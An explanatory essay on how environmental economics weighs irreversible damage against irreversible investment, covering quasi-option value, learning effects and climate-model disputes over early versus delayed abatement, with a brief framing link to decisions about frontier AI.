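# Irreversibility on both sides: what climate economics learned about acting early or waiting, and what carries over to AI

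## Two kinds of irreversibility and the cost of waiting

In environmental economics, a choice has dual irreversibility when both acting and waiting have consequences that cannot be fully undone. Climate change is the case economists have studied most. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, where much of it stays for centuries. Avoiding those emissions means building different power plants, and once a plant is built, its full cost cannot be recovered. A government that waits may therefore recognise a grave danger only after the damage is permanent, while one that acts early may find that it spent heavily against a small danger.

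Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, poses a similar dilemma. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The choice is already a practical one. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the AI company Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, even as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a halt to AI progress "infeasible and undesirable."

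### Carbon that stays, money that does not come back

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning that its harm depends on the accumulated amount and not on this year's emissions alone. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency, emissions from fossil fuels will fall by about 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but the concentration in the air will still rise by 2.2 parts per million to 427.7, 54% above the pre-industrial level. Total emissions will rise slightly once deforestation and other changes in land use are included, but the concentration would rise even if the total fell slightly. Land and oceans have taken up 49% of emissions over the past decade, so roughly half of each year's emissions adds to the stock.

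The added carbon dioxide has no single lifetime. *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023), a Duke University note, estimates that half of a given year's emissions are removed in about 30 years. Removal then slows considerably. A climate scientist consulted by the Australian news agency AAP for *Carbon atmospheric residence claim is full of gas* summarised the research as showing that most of an emission is gone within a century or two, but roughly 10 to 30% remains for many thousands of years.

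Abatement, the other side of the choice, means cutting emissions, usually by investing in cleaner equipment. Most of that spending is a sunk cost, which the spender cannot recover if the decision later looks wrong. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, described this problem for businesses well before he applied it to the environment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) explains that a firm "cannot disinvest", but can often delay and wait for news about prices and costs before it commits. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) gives the example of coal-burning utilities that must install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their exhaust. Sunk costs can also be spread over time. A utility that has committed itself to low-sulphur coal pays a premium every year that it cannot recover.

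These two facts bias an ordinary cost-benefit analysis in opposite directions. Such an analysis converts all future benefits and costs into today's money and approves the policy if the benefits exceed the costs. Pindyck argues that leaving out the chance to wait and learn more before sinking the money biases the analysis towards adopting policies too readily. Leaving out the permanence of the damage that an early policy would have prevented biases it towards adopting them too late. Pommeret and Prieur set up the problem in the same way in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*: the sunk cost of policy leads to more pollution and later action, and the sunk cost of environmental degradation has the opposite effect. The general theory does not determine which effect is larger.

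### What "irreversible" means

Every act is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get that afternoon back. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this example to show that the word "irreversible" alone conveys little. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he argued that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two more specific ideas in mind.

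One kind of irreversibility is the loss of flexibility. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining the gold would cost too much today, because owning the land lets them mine it later if costs fall. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. A regulator facing an uncertain and lasting harm also has reason to pay something to keep choices open. Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, and in principle someone can calculate how much to pay to avoid it.

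The other idea is the loss of something money cannot replace. When a species of tiger dies out, a payment equal to its estimated value does not make up for the loss, because people did not value the tigers the way they value money. Sunstein claims only that a monetary value does not fully describe the loss, and this does not imply any particular policy. Things without a substitute are not infinitely valuable, and people trade them off all the time. For example, parents take some precautions for their children and skip others.

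Climate damage includes both kinds of irreversible loss. Sunstein thought that option value best fits climate change and irreplaceable loss best fits extinction, but he also cites some estimates that warming will wipe out a significant share of the world's species.

Neither idea makes permanence alone a reason for precaution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for a special precautionary principle. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, so the useful question, in Sunstein's phrasing, is "at what cost" people can reverse a change. Cleared forest can grow back, but OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that the secondary forest may look just like the lost one and still differ in its ecology. A firm can sell its vehicles and computers, though for much less than it paid. Even the stock of carbon dioxide could in principle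 be reduced, since capturing and storing carbon could push net emissions below zero once ordinary emissions were close to it. Pindyck, writing in 2006, found that hard to imagine in practice. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also counts a loss as irreparable when a repair is possible but falls short.

International law has tended to consider only the irreversible harm from failing to act. Under the United Nations climate convention, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures where damage may be serious or irreversible, although the measures should be cost-effective. Sunstein objects that any choice may bring irreversible losses. Cutting emissions requires investment that cannot be recovered, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on lasting risks of another kind. He still concluded that the irreversible losses from climate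 change justified the irreversible spending worldwide. That conclusion depended on a judgement about how large and how likely the losses on each side were, which definitions of irreversibility alone could not settle.

### Discounting and learning

Comparing money spent today with damage decades away requires a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits are scaled down. One argument for scaling them down is that later generations will probably be richer and know more, and so will cope better with their own problems. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. In Pindyck's example, a benefit of $100 that arrives in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a rate of 2%, and $14 at 4%. If it arrives in 100 years, the figures are about $14 and $2. At 4% or more, very few policies with benefits a century away can pass a cost-benefit test.

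Pindyck insists that irreversibility matters only under uncertainty, when there is still something to learn. If everyone knew for certain what a wilderness would be worth to society in each of the next 200 years, and what a resort on the same land would earn, they could calculate the better use and would never wish to undo the choice. Climate policy involves a great deal of uncertainty about how emissions change temperatures, what higher temperatures do to people and economies, and what clean technology will cost. The official range he used for warming by 2100 was 1.4°C to 5.8°C.

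Some of that uncertainty shrinks with time alone, and some only as a technology is used on a larger scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call the first learning by waiting and the second learning by doing. Research on how the climate responds to emissions is mostly learning by waiting, whereas people find out what it costs to run an electricity grid on wind power largely by building one. Waiting delays any benefits of a technology, while scaling it up may commit society to something dangerous before anyone knows that it is.

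### A two-period comparison

A small calculation combines these pieces. There are two periods, now and later, and a danger that is real with probability p. If society waits and the danger is real, it suffers damage d in the meantime and can later repair a share s of it. Acting now costs K and prevents that damage. If society acts now and the danger turns out not to be real, it recovers a share r of K. Everyone learns whether the danger is real between the two periods. If it is, a society that waited then acts, also at cost K. This gives four possible outcomes.

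| | Danger is real (probability p) | Danger is unreal (probability 1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | K | (1−r)K |
| Wait | (1−s)d + K | 0 |

The nearest published relative is the decision tree in the OECD chapter, which also has two periods with news arriving between them. The chapter uses it to explain quasi-option value, the value of expected learning while the irreversible step is still untaken. Its worked example has one irreversible move, the clearing of a forest, whereas here both choices leave something behind. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the rule:

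Expected cost of acting now: pK + (1−p)(1−r)K

Expected cost of waiting: p(1−s)d + pK

Acting now is better when **p(1−s)d > (1−p)(1−r)K**

The term pK drops out because, if the danger is real, society spends K whether it acts now or later. The rest of the rule compares two regrets. The left side is the regret of having waited, which is the irreversible damage multiplied by the probability that it happens. The right side is the regret of having acted, which is the unrecoverable money multiplied by the probability that nobody needed to spend it. The left side corresponds to Pindyck's "bad news principle", under which lasting damage makes the possibility of a worse danger than expected count in favour of early action. The right side corresponds to his "good news principle", under which lasting equipment makes the possibility of a milder danger count against it. The rule also supports his point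 about certainty, since society should act if p is 1, however little of its money it could recover, because the right side is then zero, and should not act if p is 0, because the left side is then zero.

Suppose p = 0.2, d = 50 and K = 20, and nothing is recoverable on either side, so r = s = 0. The left side is 0.2 × 50 = 10 and the right side is 0.8 × 20 = 16. Since 10 is less than 16, society should wait. In total, acting now costs 20 for certain, while waiting costs 0.2 × (50 + 20) = 14 on average.

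Comparing only acting now with never acting would miss the value of waiting. Suppose that doing nothing in both periods leads to a total loss of 200 if the danger is real. The expected loss from never acting is then 40, twice the cost of acting, so acting now is better than never acting. Waiting is better than either, and the 6 units by which it beats acting now are its option value in this example.

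If society could recover half of K, the right side would fall to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The left side, at 10, would then be larger, so society should act now, even though the estimates of how likely and how bad the danger is haven't changed. With none of K recoverable, acting now is worthwhile only if the danger is at least about 29% likely. With half of K recoverable, that threshold falls to about 17%. If half the damage is repairable as well, the left side drops to 5, which is less than 8, so society should again wait. Equal recoverable shares on the two sides cancel out, so recoverability can change the decision only if the shares differ.

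### What the comparison takes for granted

The rule treats society as risk-neutral, so a one-in-five chance of losing 70 is no worse than a sure loss of 14. Many people would reasonably disagree if 70 were most of what they had. Suppose a society has total wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, which means it minds losses in proportion to what it has left. Waiting is then as bad for it as a sure loss of about 21, so it should pay the 20 to act now, even if it could recover none of that money later.

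The example also leaves out discounting, which usually strengthens the case for waiting because later costs count for less. If it takes 30 years to learn the truth and the discount rate is 2%, the later payment of 20 is worth about 11 today. The expected cost of waiting then falls from 14 to about 12, even if the damage of 50 is not discounted.

The result depends far more on the assumption that the learning arrives in time. Suppose nobody knows any more in the second period than before, but acting still looks worthwhile because continued inaction threatens large enough losses. Society then pays K anyway, after risking damage while it waited. Waiting costs 10 + 20 = 30 on average, against 20 for acting at once, so delay makes sense in the worked example only because society expects to learn more before it has to decide.

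The calculation also holds K constant and makes the choice all or nothing. In practice, abatement may get cheaper as technology improves, or more expensive if a late start forces society to cut emissions fast. Pindyck notes that when costs rise more than proportionally with the size of the cut, cutting some amount now can be worthwhile just to avoid cutting twice as much later. People may also learn by acting, but the model includes only learning by waiting.

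Setting d = 50 assumes that someone can put a figure on the damage, which is in doubt when money can't replace what is lost. It also assumes that a society able to act still exists in the second period, but some of the dangers people fear from advanced AI would leave no such society. The calculation also leaves out who pays. Sunstein observes that in climate policy, poor countries stand to gain most from strong precautions but can least afford to pay for them.

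## 1974–1989: Quasi-option value and the case for preservation

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying a simpler problem, in which only one of the choices was permanent. A planner has a tract of wild land and can develop it now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development is irreversible, but a planner who leaves the land alone this year can still develop it next year. The planner knows what immediate development would earn but will learn only later how much the wild land is worth.

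Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The French economist Claude Henry (1974) studied it in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* through the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Throughout the 1970s, Henry combined theory with detailed case studies of environmental decisions (Linnemer 2026, *Man of Merit*).

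Cost-benefit analysts often replace an uncertain benefit with its average before comparing options. Both 1974 papers showed that this shortcut biases the decision towards development whenever the planner can expect to learn more, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

### Why averaging biases the decision

Suppose the planner can expect the following total benefits, in today's money. Developing later earns a little less than developing now, because the land produces nothing in the meantime.

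| | Wild land proves valuable (probability 0.4) | Wild land proves worthless (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then develop | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, then preserve | 12 | 0 |

Preservation is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 on average. Developing later is worth 5 and developing now is worth 6, so a planner who works with this average develops now.

Now suppose the payoffs and probabilities stay the same, but biologists will establish what the land is worth before the second decision. If it is valuable, the planner keeps it and gets 12. If it is worthless, the planner develops it and gets 5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8, which is more than 6, so the planner should wait.

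The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 7.8 − 5 = 2.8. It also equals 0.4 × (12 − 5), the chance that the news will change the planner's decision multiplied by the gain from being able to change it.

The shortcut fails because it averages before choosing, whereas the planner will choose after the news arrives. Write θ for the unknown state of the world, and B(0, θ) and B(1, θ) for the later benefits of preserving and developing. Then

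E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] ≥ max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the average over possible states. The left side is 7.8 in the example and the right side is 5. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive the inequality from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. It can never run the other way, since a planner who learns something useless can simply ignore it.

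More uncertainty makes learning more valuable. If the wild land were worth 24 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, its average value would still be 4.8, but the quasi-option value would rise to 0.2 × (24 − 5) = 3.8. More accurate information also makes waiting more valuable. In the original example, if biologists gave the right answer 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 6.64, and the planner should still wait. If they were right only 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 5.48, and the planner should develop. Waiting is the better choice only when their accuracy exceeds about 69%.

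Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a partly hypothetical case, a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders hoped to use the plant, a perennial, to produce perennial corn. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any future benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it would. The average future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, and developing at once made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. The figures depend on assumed probabilities, so they are weak evidence about Jalisco, but they illustrate that learning can matter even when preservation has the lower average future benefit.

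### A tax on development

The quasi-option value can be used as a notional tax on developing now. A planner who ignores future learning but must subtract 2.8 from the benefit of developing now gets 6 − 2.8 = 3.2. This is less than the 5 from waiting, so the planner correctly waits.

The tax does not always stop development. If developing now were worth 8 instead of 6, the planner would compare 5.2 with 5 and go ahead, although the quasi-option value would still be 2.8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had disputed that quasi-option value was always positive. They thought Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had also written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility lowers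 the action's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

The two sides did agree that quasi-option value is a correction to an analysis that left out learning, not a separate benefit to measure, as tourism income is. An analyst who has already worked out what the planner would do after each possible piece of news has included it, so adding it would count it twice.

### Two option values and the value of information

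Economists who study business investment use a similarly named measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in 1994. For some years economists disagreed about whether the two measures were the same. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) compares them by asking what the planner could get under different assumptions about the future.

If the choice is now or never, developing yields 6 and preserving yields 4.8 on average, so the ordinary net present value of development is 1.2. If the planner can postpone the decision but won't learn anything, waiting yields 5. Traeger calls the extra 0.2 the simple option value, which comes from being able to develop later even without learning anything. Learning adds another 2.8, the quasi-option value.

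The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the best result the planner can get when able to wait and learn, minus the best result when the choice is now or never. In the example it is max{6, 7.8} − max{6, 4.8} = 1.8. The saving of 6 in the earlier abatement example was an option value in this sense.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value of developing now | 6 − 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Simple option value | 5 − 4.8 | 0.2 |
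| Quasi-option value | 7.8 − 5 | 2.8 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 7.8 − 6 | 1.8 |

Both measures lead to the right decision if the planner uses them properly. The planner should wait if the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value exceeds the net present value, as it does here (3.0 against 1.2). With the Dixit–Pindyck measure, any positive value is a reason to wait, and if it is zero the planner can rely on the ordinary net present value. Traeger finds the Dixit–Pindyck measure more direct as a decision rule, and quasi-option value more useful for seeing how much of the case for waiting comes from learning.

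W. Michael Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth if the planner has not developed the land. But a planner who expected no news would have developed it and received 6, so the news improves the planner's overall result by only 7.8 − 6 = 1.8. This equals the Dixit–Pindyck value here because immediate development is the best choice without news, whether or not the planner could postpone it.

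The distinction matters when information costs money. If the biologists charged 2.5 for their study, a planner who looked only at the quasi-option value of 2.8 would hire them and end up with 5.3, less than the 6 from developing at once. The study is worth at most 1.8. If developing now yielded 8, the study would be worth nothing, because developing at once would be better than waiting even for perfect information.

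### When better information favours flexibility

So far the planner has had to develop all of the land or none of it. In that case, it is easy to prove the irreversibility effect, that expecting to learn more favours the more flexible choice today. Information can help only a planner who has kept the land, so better information makes keeping it more attractive without changing the value of developing it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger also reported strong support for the effect in the laboratory, where subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions.

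Choosing how much to develop is harder than choosing whether to develop, and even the definition of quasi-option value becomes ambiguous, as Graham-Tomasi (1985) showed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*. When the choice is all or nothing, the total gain from learning is also the right tax on development. With partial development and diminishing returns, the right tax applies to the last acre developed and generally differs from the total gain. Graham-Tomasi still found that a planner who expects better information should develop less wilderness.

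Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for when this reasoning works. A decision-maker chooses an amount x₁, receives some news, and then chooses x₂ from whatever options x₁ has left open. Write C(x₁) for those options, zᵢ for the possible states of the world, ξᵢ for the probability the decision-maker gives each state after the news, and U for the benefit. The best that the decision-maker can then expect is

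J(x₁, ξ) = max Σᵢ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ), choosing x₂ from C(x₁)

Epstein's condition concerns ∂J/∂x₁, the value of a little more x₁ once the news is in, and how it varies with the beliefs ξ:

- If ∂J/∂x₁ is **convex** in ξ, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x₁ is **concave** in ξ, better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

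Here, one source of information is "better" than another only if every possible user would do at least as well with it. The condition also assumes that J is smooth and has diminishing returns in x₁.

Convexity means, roughly, that swings in the news raise the average value of an extra unit. In Epstein's example, a planner irreversibly turns farmland into highways. Let x₁ be the farmland left unpaved in the first period. If later news favours highways, an extra acre of farmland adds no value, because the planner would pave it anyway. If the news favours farms, the extra acre adds value, and it adds more when the news is stronger. The planner thus gains from good news about farms without losing equally from bad news. The value of the acre is therefore convex in beliefs, so a planner who expects better information paves less now.

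It also follows that if the planner would keep all the remaining farmland after either of two reports, being able to tell them apart does not affect how much to pave today.

Epstein's savings example shows how the effect can fail. A person divides wealth between three periods and will learn more about the return on savings before the second decision. Money spent now can't be recovered, so saving seems more flexible, and better information is a reason to save more to make use of it. But better information also makes the person better off later for any given amount saved, which is a reason to spend more today. The result depends on α, the person's relative risk aversion, which in this model also determines how willing they are to shift spending between periods. Better information raises saving if α is below 1, lowers it if α is above 1, and has no effect if α equals 1.

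Later work supports this conclusion. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognised, but fails when people are reluctant enough to shift consumption over time. It holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The prospect of learning is therefore a solid argument against an all-or-nothing irreversible step, but a weaker guide to how large a step to take, which is the main question in abatement policy.

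### Information that only development can supply

All of these results assume that new information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, in which development itself produces the information. Later models of AI adoption use the same distinction, between learning by waiting and learning by doing.

If the information comes only from development, they write, it "surely requires no algebra" to see that the case for some development becomes stronger. Their example is oil off the California coast, where companies drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds commercial quantities of oil. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier makes a similar argument about releasing genetically modified organisms: the irreversibility effect can disappear if new information comes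 only from an irreversible commitment.

The word "some" matters, though. In the earlier example of the tract of wild land, suppose that nobody can learn its value without developing part of it, but that developing a tenth is enough. The planner gets 0.6 from that tenth and can then make an informed choice about the rest, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.62. Developing everything yields 6, and leaving everything alone yields 5 because the planner learns nothing, so a small trial is best. But if the planner had to develop the whole tract to learn its value, the information would come too late to affect the decision. How much development it takes to learn something useful is an empirical question, and Fisher and Hanemann insist that the policy depends on the answer.

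They also doubted that dependent learning was common in the cases people usually cited. The main uncertainty in those cases was the value of preservation, such as whether a plant had medicinal uses, and scientists could study that without clearing its habitat. Graham-Tomasi makes a similar distinction between energy exploration in a wilderness, which reveals what further exploration is worth, and cutting a known stock of timber, which reveals little about the value of the forest. This seems right for forests, but less obviously so for a new technology, whose harms and benefits may both become clear only when it is used.

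### Why climate policy is not like a dam

In the original theory, preservation is the reversible choice. Graham-Tomasi noticed that it can be irreversible too, since politicians may find it impossible to reopen an area legally protected as wilderness. Construction also involves sunk costs, but in the classic cases these strengthen the argument for preservation.

Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, gives the example of a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Building the dam is irreversible in two ways, because nobody can restore the valley's ecosystems or recover the money spent on the concrete. Both are reasons to wait for more information before building.

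In climate policy, preserving the environment itself requires investment, so the irreversibility of environmental damage and that of investment favor opposite choices. The prospect of learning more could therefore justify either more or less abatement today.

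## 1990–1998: Climate models set the two irreversibilities against each other

In the 1990s economists tried to settle whether the two irreversibilities favored acting early or waiting by using integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy and the climate to compare policies. One of the best known was DICE, built by the American economist William Nordhaus. A modeller can assume that people will know in 2020 how bad warming is, or that they will never know, and see how the best policy for the next few years changes.

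The answers differed. As Ha-Duong summarised them, Nordhaus found in 1994 that introducing uncertainty into DICE raised the best rate of emission cuts by about 50%. Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg found in 1993 that the best policy for the next 20 to 40 years was roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved. Charles Kolstad found that the prospect of learning was generally a reason to cut less, as did Alistair and David Ulph.

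### Three assumptions about learning

Some of these studies addressed different questions. Modellers distinguished three cases. In "learn then act", everyone knows the truth before the first decision. In "act then learn", society makes its first decision under uncertainty and its later ones with better knowledge. In "never learn", it makes every decision under the initial uncertainty. Only a comparison of "act then learn" with "never learn" isolates the effect that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had described, because society is equally uncertain today in both cases and the only difference is whether it expects to learn more.

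Alan Manne and Richard Richels, who pioneered step-by-step decisions in climate models, made a different comparison in 1992. They assumed a 60% chance that society would need no limit on emissions, a 24% chance that it would need one limit, and a 16% chance that it would need another. They worked out the best hedge, meaning the early cuts that make sense before anyone knows which case is true, and compared it with the policies for a society that knew from the start. The difference in cost is the value of perfect information. It measures what research is worth, but not whether expecting the results should make today's policy stricter. Ha-Duong thought they could have examined that question by comparing the hedge with the best policy for the average limit.

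Nordhaus's 50% has a similar problem, because it comes from comparing a model with uncertainty to one without. Uncertainty can justify larger cuts even without any learning, for instance because the possibility of very high damages raises the average. *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy* (Webster, 2000) reviewed the studies that did isolate learning, including Nordhaus's, and reported that it had almost no effect on the first decision. Learning led to slightly more abatement in Nordhaus's results and slightly less in the Ulphs'.

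Modellers also choose when knowledge arrives in their models. In *Fixing global carbon emissions*, Yohe objected that the near-term advice from hedging studies, including his own, rested on arbitrary assumptions about how and when the future would become clearer.

### A ban on negative emissions

Kolstad and the Ulphs represented the permanence of carbon by assuming that emissions can fall to zero but not below it. A society that has emitted too much can therefore stop adding to the stock but cannot remove any of it.

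The ban on removing carbon affects today's choice only if society might later want to remove some. If even the worst news would only lead society to cut emissions from ten units to two, it would act the same way with or without the ban.

A small example shows how much this matters. In each of two periods, emitting x brings a benefit of 10x − x²/2, so a society with no climate damage would emit 10 each time. Total emissions cause damage of θ(x₁ + x₂)²/2, where θ is uncertain. The table gives the best first-period emissions.

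| Possible values of θ | Never learn | Learn, removal possible | Learn, removal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0 (95%) or 10 (5%) | 5.0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| 3 (98%) or 53 (2%) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In the first row, society emits more today because it expects to learn, even though the example contains no sunk investment. If θ turns out to be 1, society will cut later emissions to 2, and being able to do so makes each unit emitted today less dangerous. The ban makes no difference, because society never wants emissions below zero. In the second row, the bad news is ten times worse, and society would want to remove carbon if it arrived. The ban therefore lowers today's emissions from 9.1 to 6.7, but they are still higher than without learning. The prospect of learning justifies emitting less today only in the third row, where damage is serious even in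 the better case and there is a slight chance of something far worse.

The reason lies in the harm done by one more unit today, once society has chosen its best response:

θ(x₁ + 10)/(1 + θ) while later emissions are above zero

θx₁ once they have reached zero

The first expression rises less than proportionally with θ, because society cuts emissions more when the news is worse. The second rises in proportion to θ, because there are no emissions left to cut. The curve therefore flattens and then turns sharply upwards. It is neither concave nor convex, so neither of Epstein's conditions applies. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, proved that even the simplest model of global warming fails both conditions. They then derived their own sufficient condition and added learning to an existing empirical model. For most parameter values, the prospect of better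 information lowered the best level of current abatement.

This result seriously weakened a common argument that we should cut emissions more now simply because carbon is irreversible and we will learn more. But it was narrower than some readers thought. Times Higher Education presented the paper as claiming that increasing emissions might even be beneficial, whereas the Ulphs compared the best amount of abatement with and without expected learning, and that amount can be well above zero in both cases.

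It also complicates Ha-Duong's way of interpreting the models. He took a stricter policy under learning as a sign that environmental irreversibility outweighed investment irreversibility, and a looser policy as a sign of the reverse. In the first row of the table, the policy is looser even though no capital is sunk, so a looser policy alone does not show that sunk capital is responsible.

Webster gives two reasons why learning mattered so little in these models. The ban never came into force, and greenhouse gases build up so slowly that a decade's emissions hardly change the total. Ha-Duong noted that even the most extreme cuts then proposed would lower the 2020 concentration, which he expected to be about 400 parts per million, by only 12. Webster also proved, more generally, that expected learning affects today's decision only if today's emissions change the cost of emitting a little more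 or less later. If they only add a fixed amount to future damage, today's best choice is the same whether anyone learns or not.

The ban therefore depends on two assumptions: that damage will not be bad enough to make people want to remove carbon from the air, and that they could not remove it if they wanted to. Modellers have since revised the second assumption. In *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions*, a later study using an updated DICE, the best policy includes carbon removal.

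### What counts as sunk capital

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, put both kinds of irreversibility into one two-period model. Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, describe how its results depend on the speed of learning. If knowledge arrives slowly compared with the rates at which pollution decays and capital wears out, learning has no influence, because little of the first period's pollution or capital remains by then. If knowledge arrives sooner, the two irreversibilities can have opposite effects, and the outcome depends on those two rates and on the expected damage.

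Kolstad then ran simulations in a model of economic growth. Catastrophes aside, investment had the stronger effect, and greenhouse gas accumulation had no significant effect. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), he suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it keeps more flexibility. He did not conclude that governments should do nothing.

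The result depends heavily on what "sunk" means. Kolstad treated capital as sunk if it lasts a long time. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, objected that what matters is whether the owner can turn the equipment back into something useful, and durable equipment may be easy to convert. In their own model, which has no learning, the long-run rate of investment did not change when capital was harder to convert, but it rose when the pollutant decayed more slowly. Pommeret and Prieur questioned Kolstad's assumption that abatement equipment puts an upper limit on later emissions, because a firm with cleaner equipment can still emit more by producing more.

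The economists Brekke and Lystad raised a more damaging problem in 2000. Bretteville and Aaheim report that Brekke and Lystad noticed Kolstad's model assumed capital never wears out, and showed that even a small rate of depreciation reversed his conclusion. Another assumption was that today's emissions do not affect the chance of a catastrophe. In a three-period model from 1997, Asbjørn Torvanger let that chance depend on what people do, and found that climate irreversibility outweighed the irreversibility of investment. Kolstad's finding therefore depends on particular assumptions, and is a poor basis for claiming that sunk investment generally matters more than lasting damage.

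### Early or late cuts to the same ceiling

A parallel dispute was about how soon governments should start cutting emissions if they had agreed on a ceiling for carbon dioxide in the air and wanted to stay below it. This dispute left aside the amount of damage.

A working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, had drawn illustrative paths to CO2 ceilings between 350 and 750 parts per million (ppm) without asking whether economies dependent on fossil fuels could realistically follow them. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, drew new paths that took the economy into account. On these paths, emissions stayed close to business as usual for longer, then fell more steeply. Later cuts cost less in today's money because of discounting,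 and they let owners use existing equipment until it wears out.

Many people read this as advice to do nothing yet, despite the warnings that came with it. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) argued that these readers had confused action with abatement. If an economy changes slowly, large emissions cuts later may require immediate action, such as changing what gets built.

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put this slowness into a model called DIAM. Apart from a scale factor and steady technical progress, the yearly cost of abatement in the model is proportional to

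x² + D²A²

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the change in that share since the previous year, and D is the time in years that the energy system takes to change. The first term is the lasting cost of running a cleaner economy. The second is the cost of getting there. If an economy reaches a cut of x in n equal yearly steps, the second term adds up to D²x²/n before discounting, so halving the time available doubles the cost of adjustment.

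Existing models behaved as if D were about 20 years, roughly the time it takes to replace cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 years was more realistic, because buildings, roads and cities last longer than machines, and because mines, ports, pipelines and power stations depend on one another. Without special policies, new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their eventual potential.

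The next table shows the best cuts in 2020, relative to business as usual and on top of any cuts that cost nothing. In the last column, the ceiling is equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm, and society finds out which in 2020.

| Inertia and discount rate | 450 ppm, known | 550 ppm, known | 550 ppm on average, learned in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, 5% | 19% | 3% | 9% |
| 20 years, 3% | 23% | 5% | 12% |
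| 50 years, 5% | 20% | 4% | 11% |
| 50 years, 3% | 24% | 7% | 14% |

The best early cut is at least twice as large when the ceiling is uncertain as when it is known to be 550. If the ceiling turns out to be 650, society has wasted some money by cutting early, but if it turns out to be 450, society has to cut emissions quickly, which costs more than the money wasted in the first case.

Inertia changes these percentages modestly but has a large effect on the cost of delay. At a 3% discount rate, starting in 2020 instead of 1997 raises the total cost of staying below 450 ppm by 25% if D is 20 years and by 70% if it is 50 years. For a ceiling of 550 ppm, the increases are only 3% and 10%, because there is still time to adjust. Wigley and colleagues' argument for later cuts therefore holds up reasonably well if people know that 550 ppm is safe, but badly if they may have to stay below 450 ppm.

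In this model, the case for early cuts comes from inertia and the chance of a strict limit, and the prospect of learning weakens it. The model forbids exceeding the ceiling, so a society that never learned which ceiling applied would have to plan for 450 throughout. With 50 years of inertia and 3% discounting, its best cut by 2020 would be 24%. That would fall to 21% if it expected to learn the ceiling in 2035, and to 14% if it expected to learn it in 2020.

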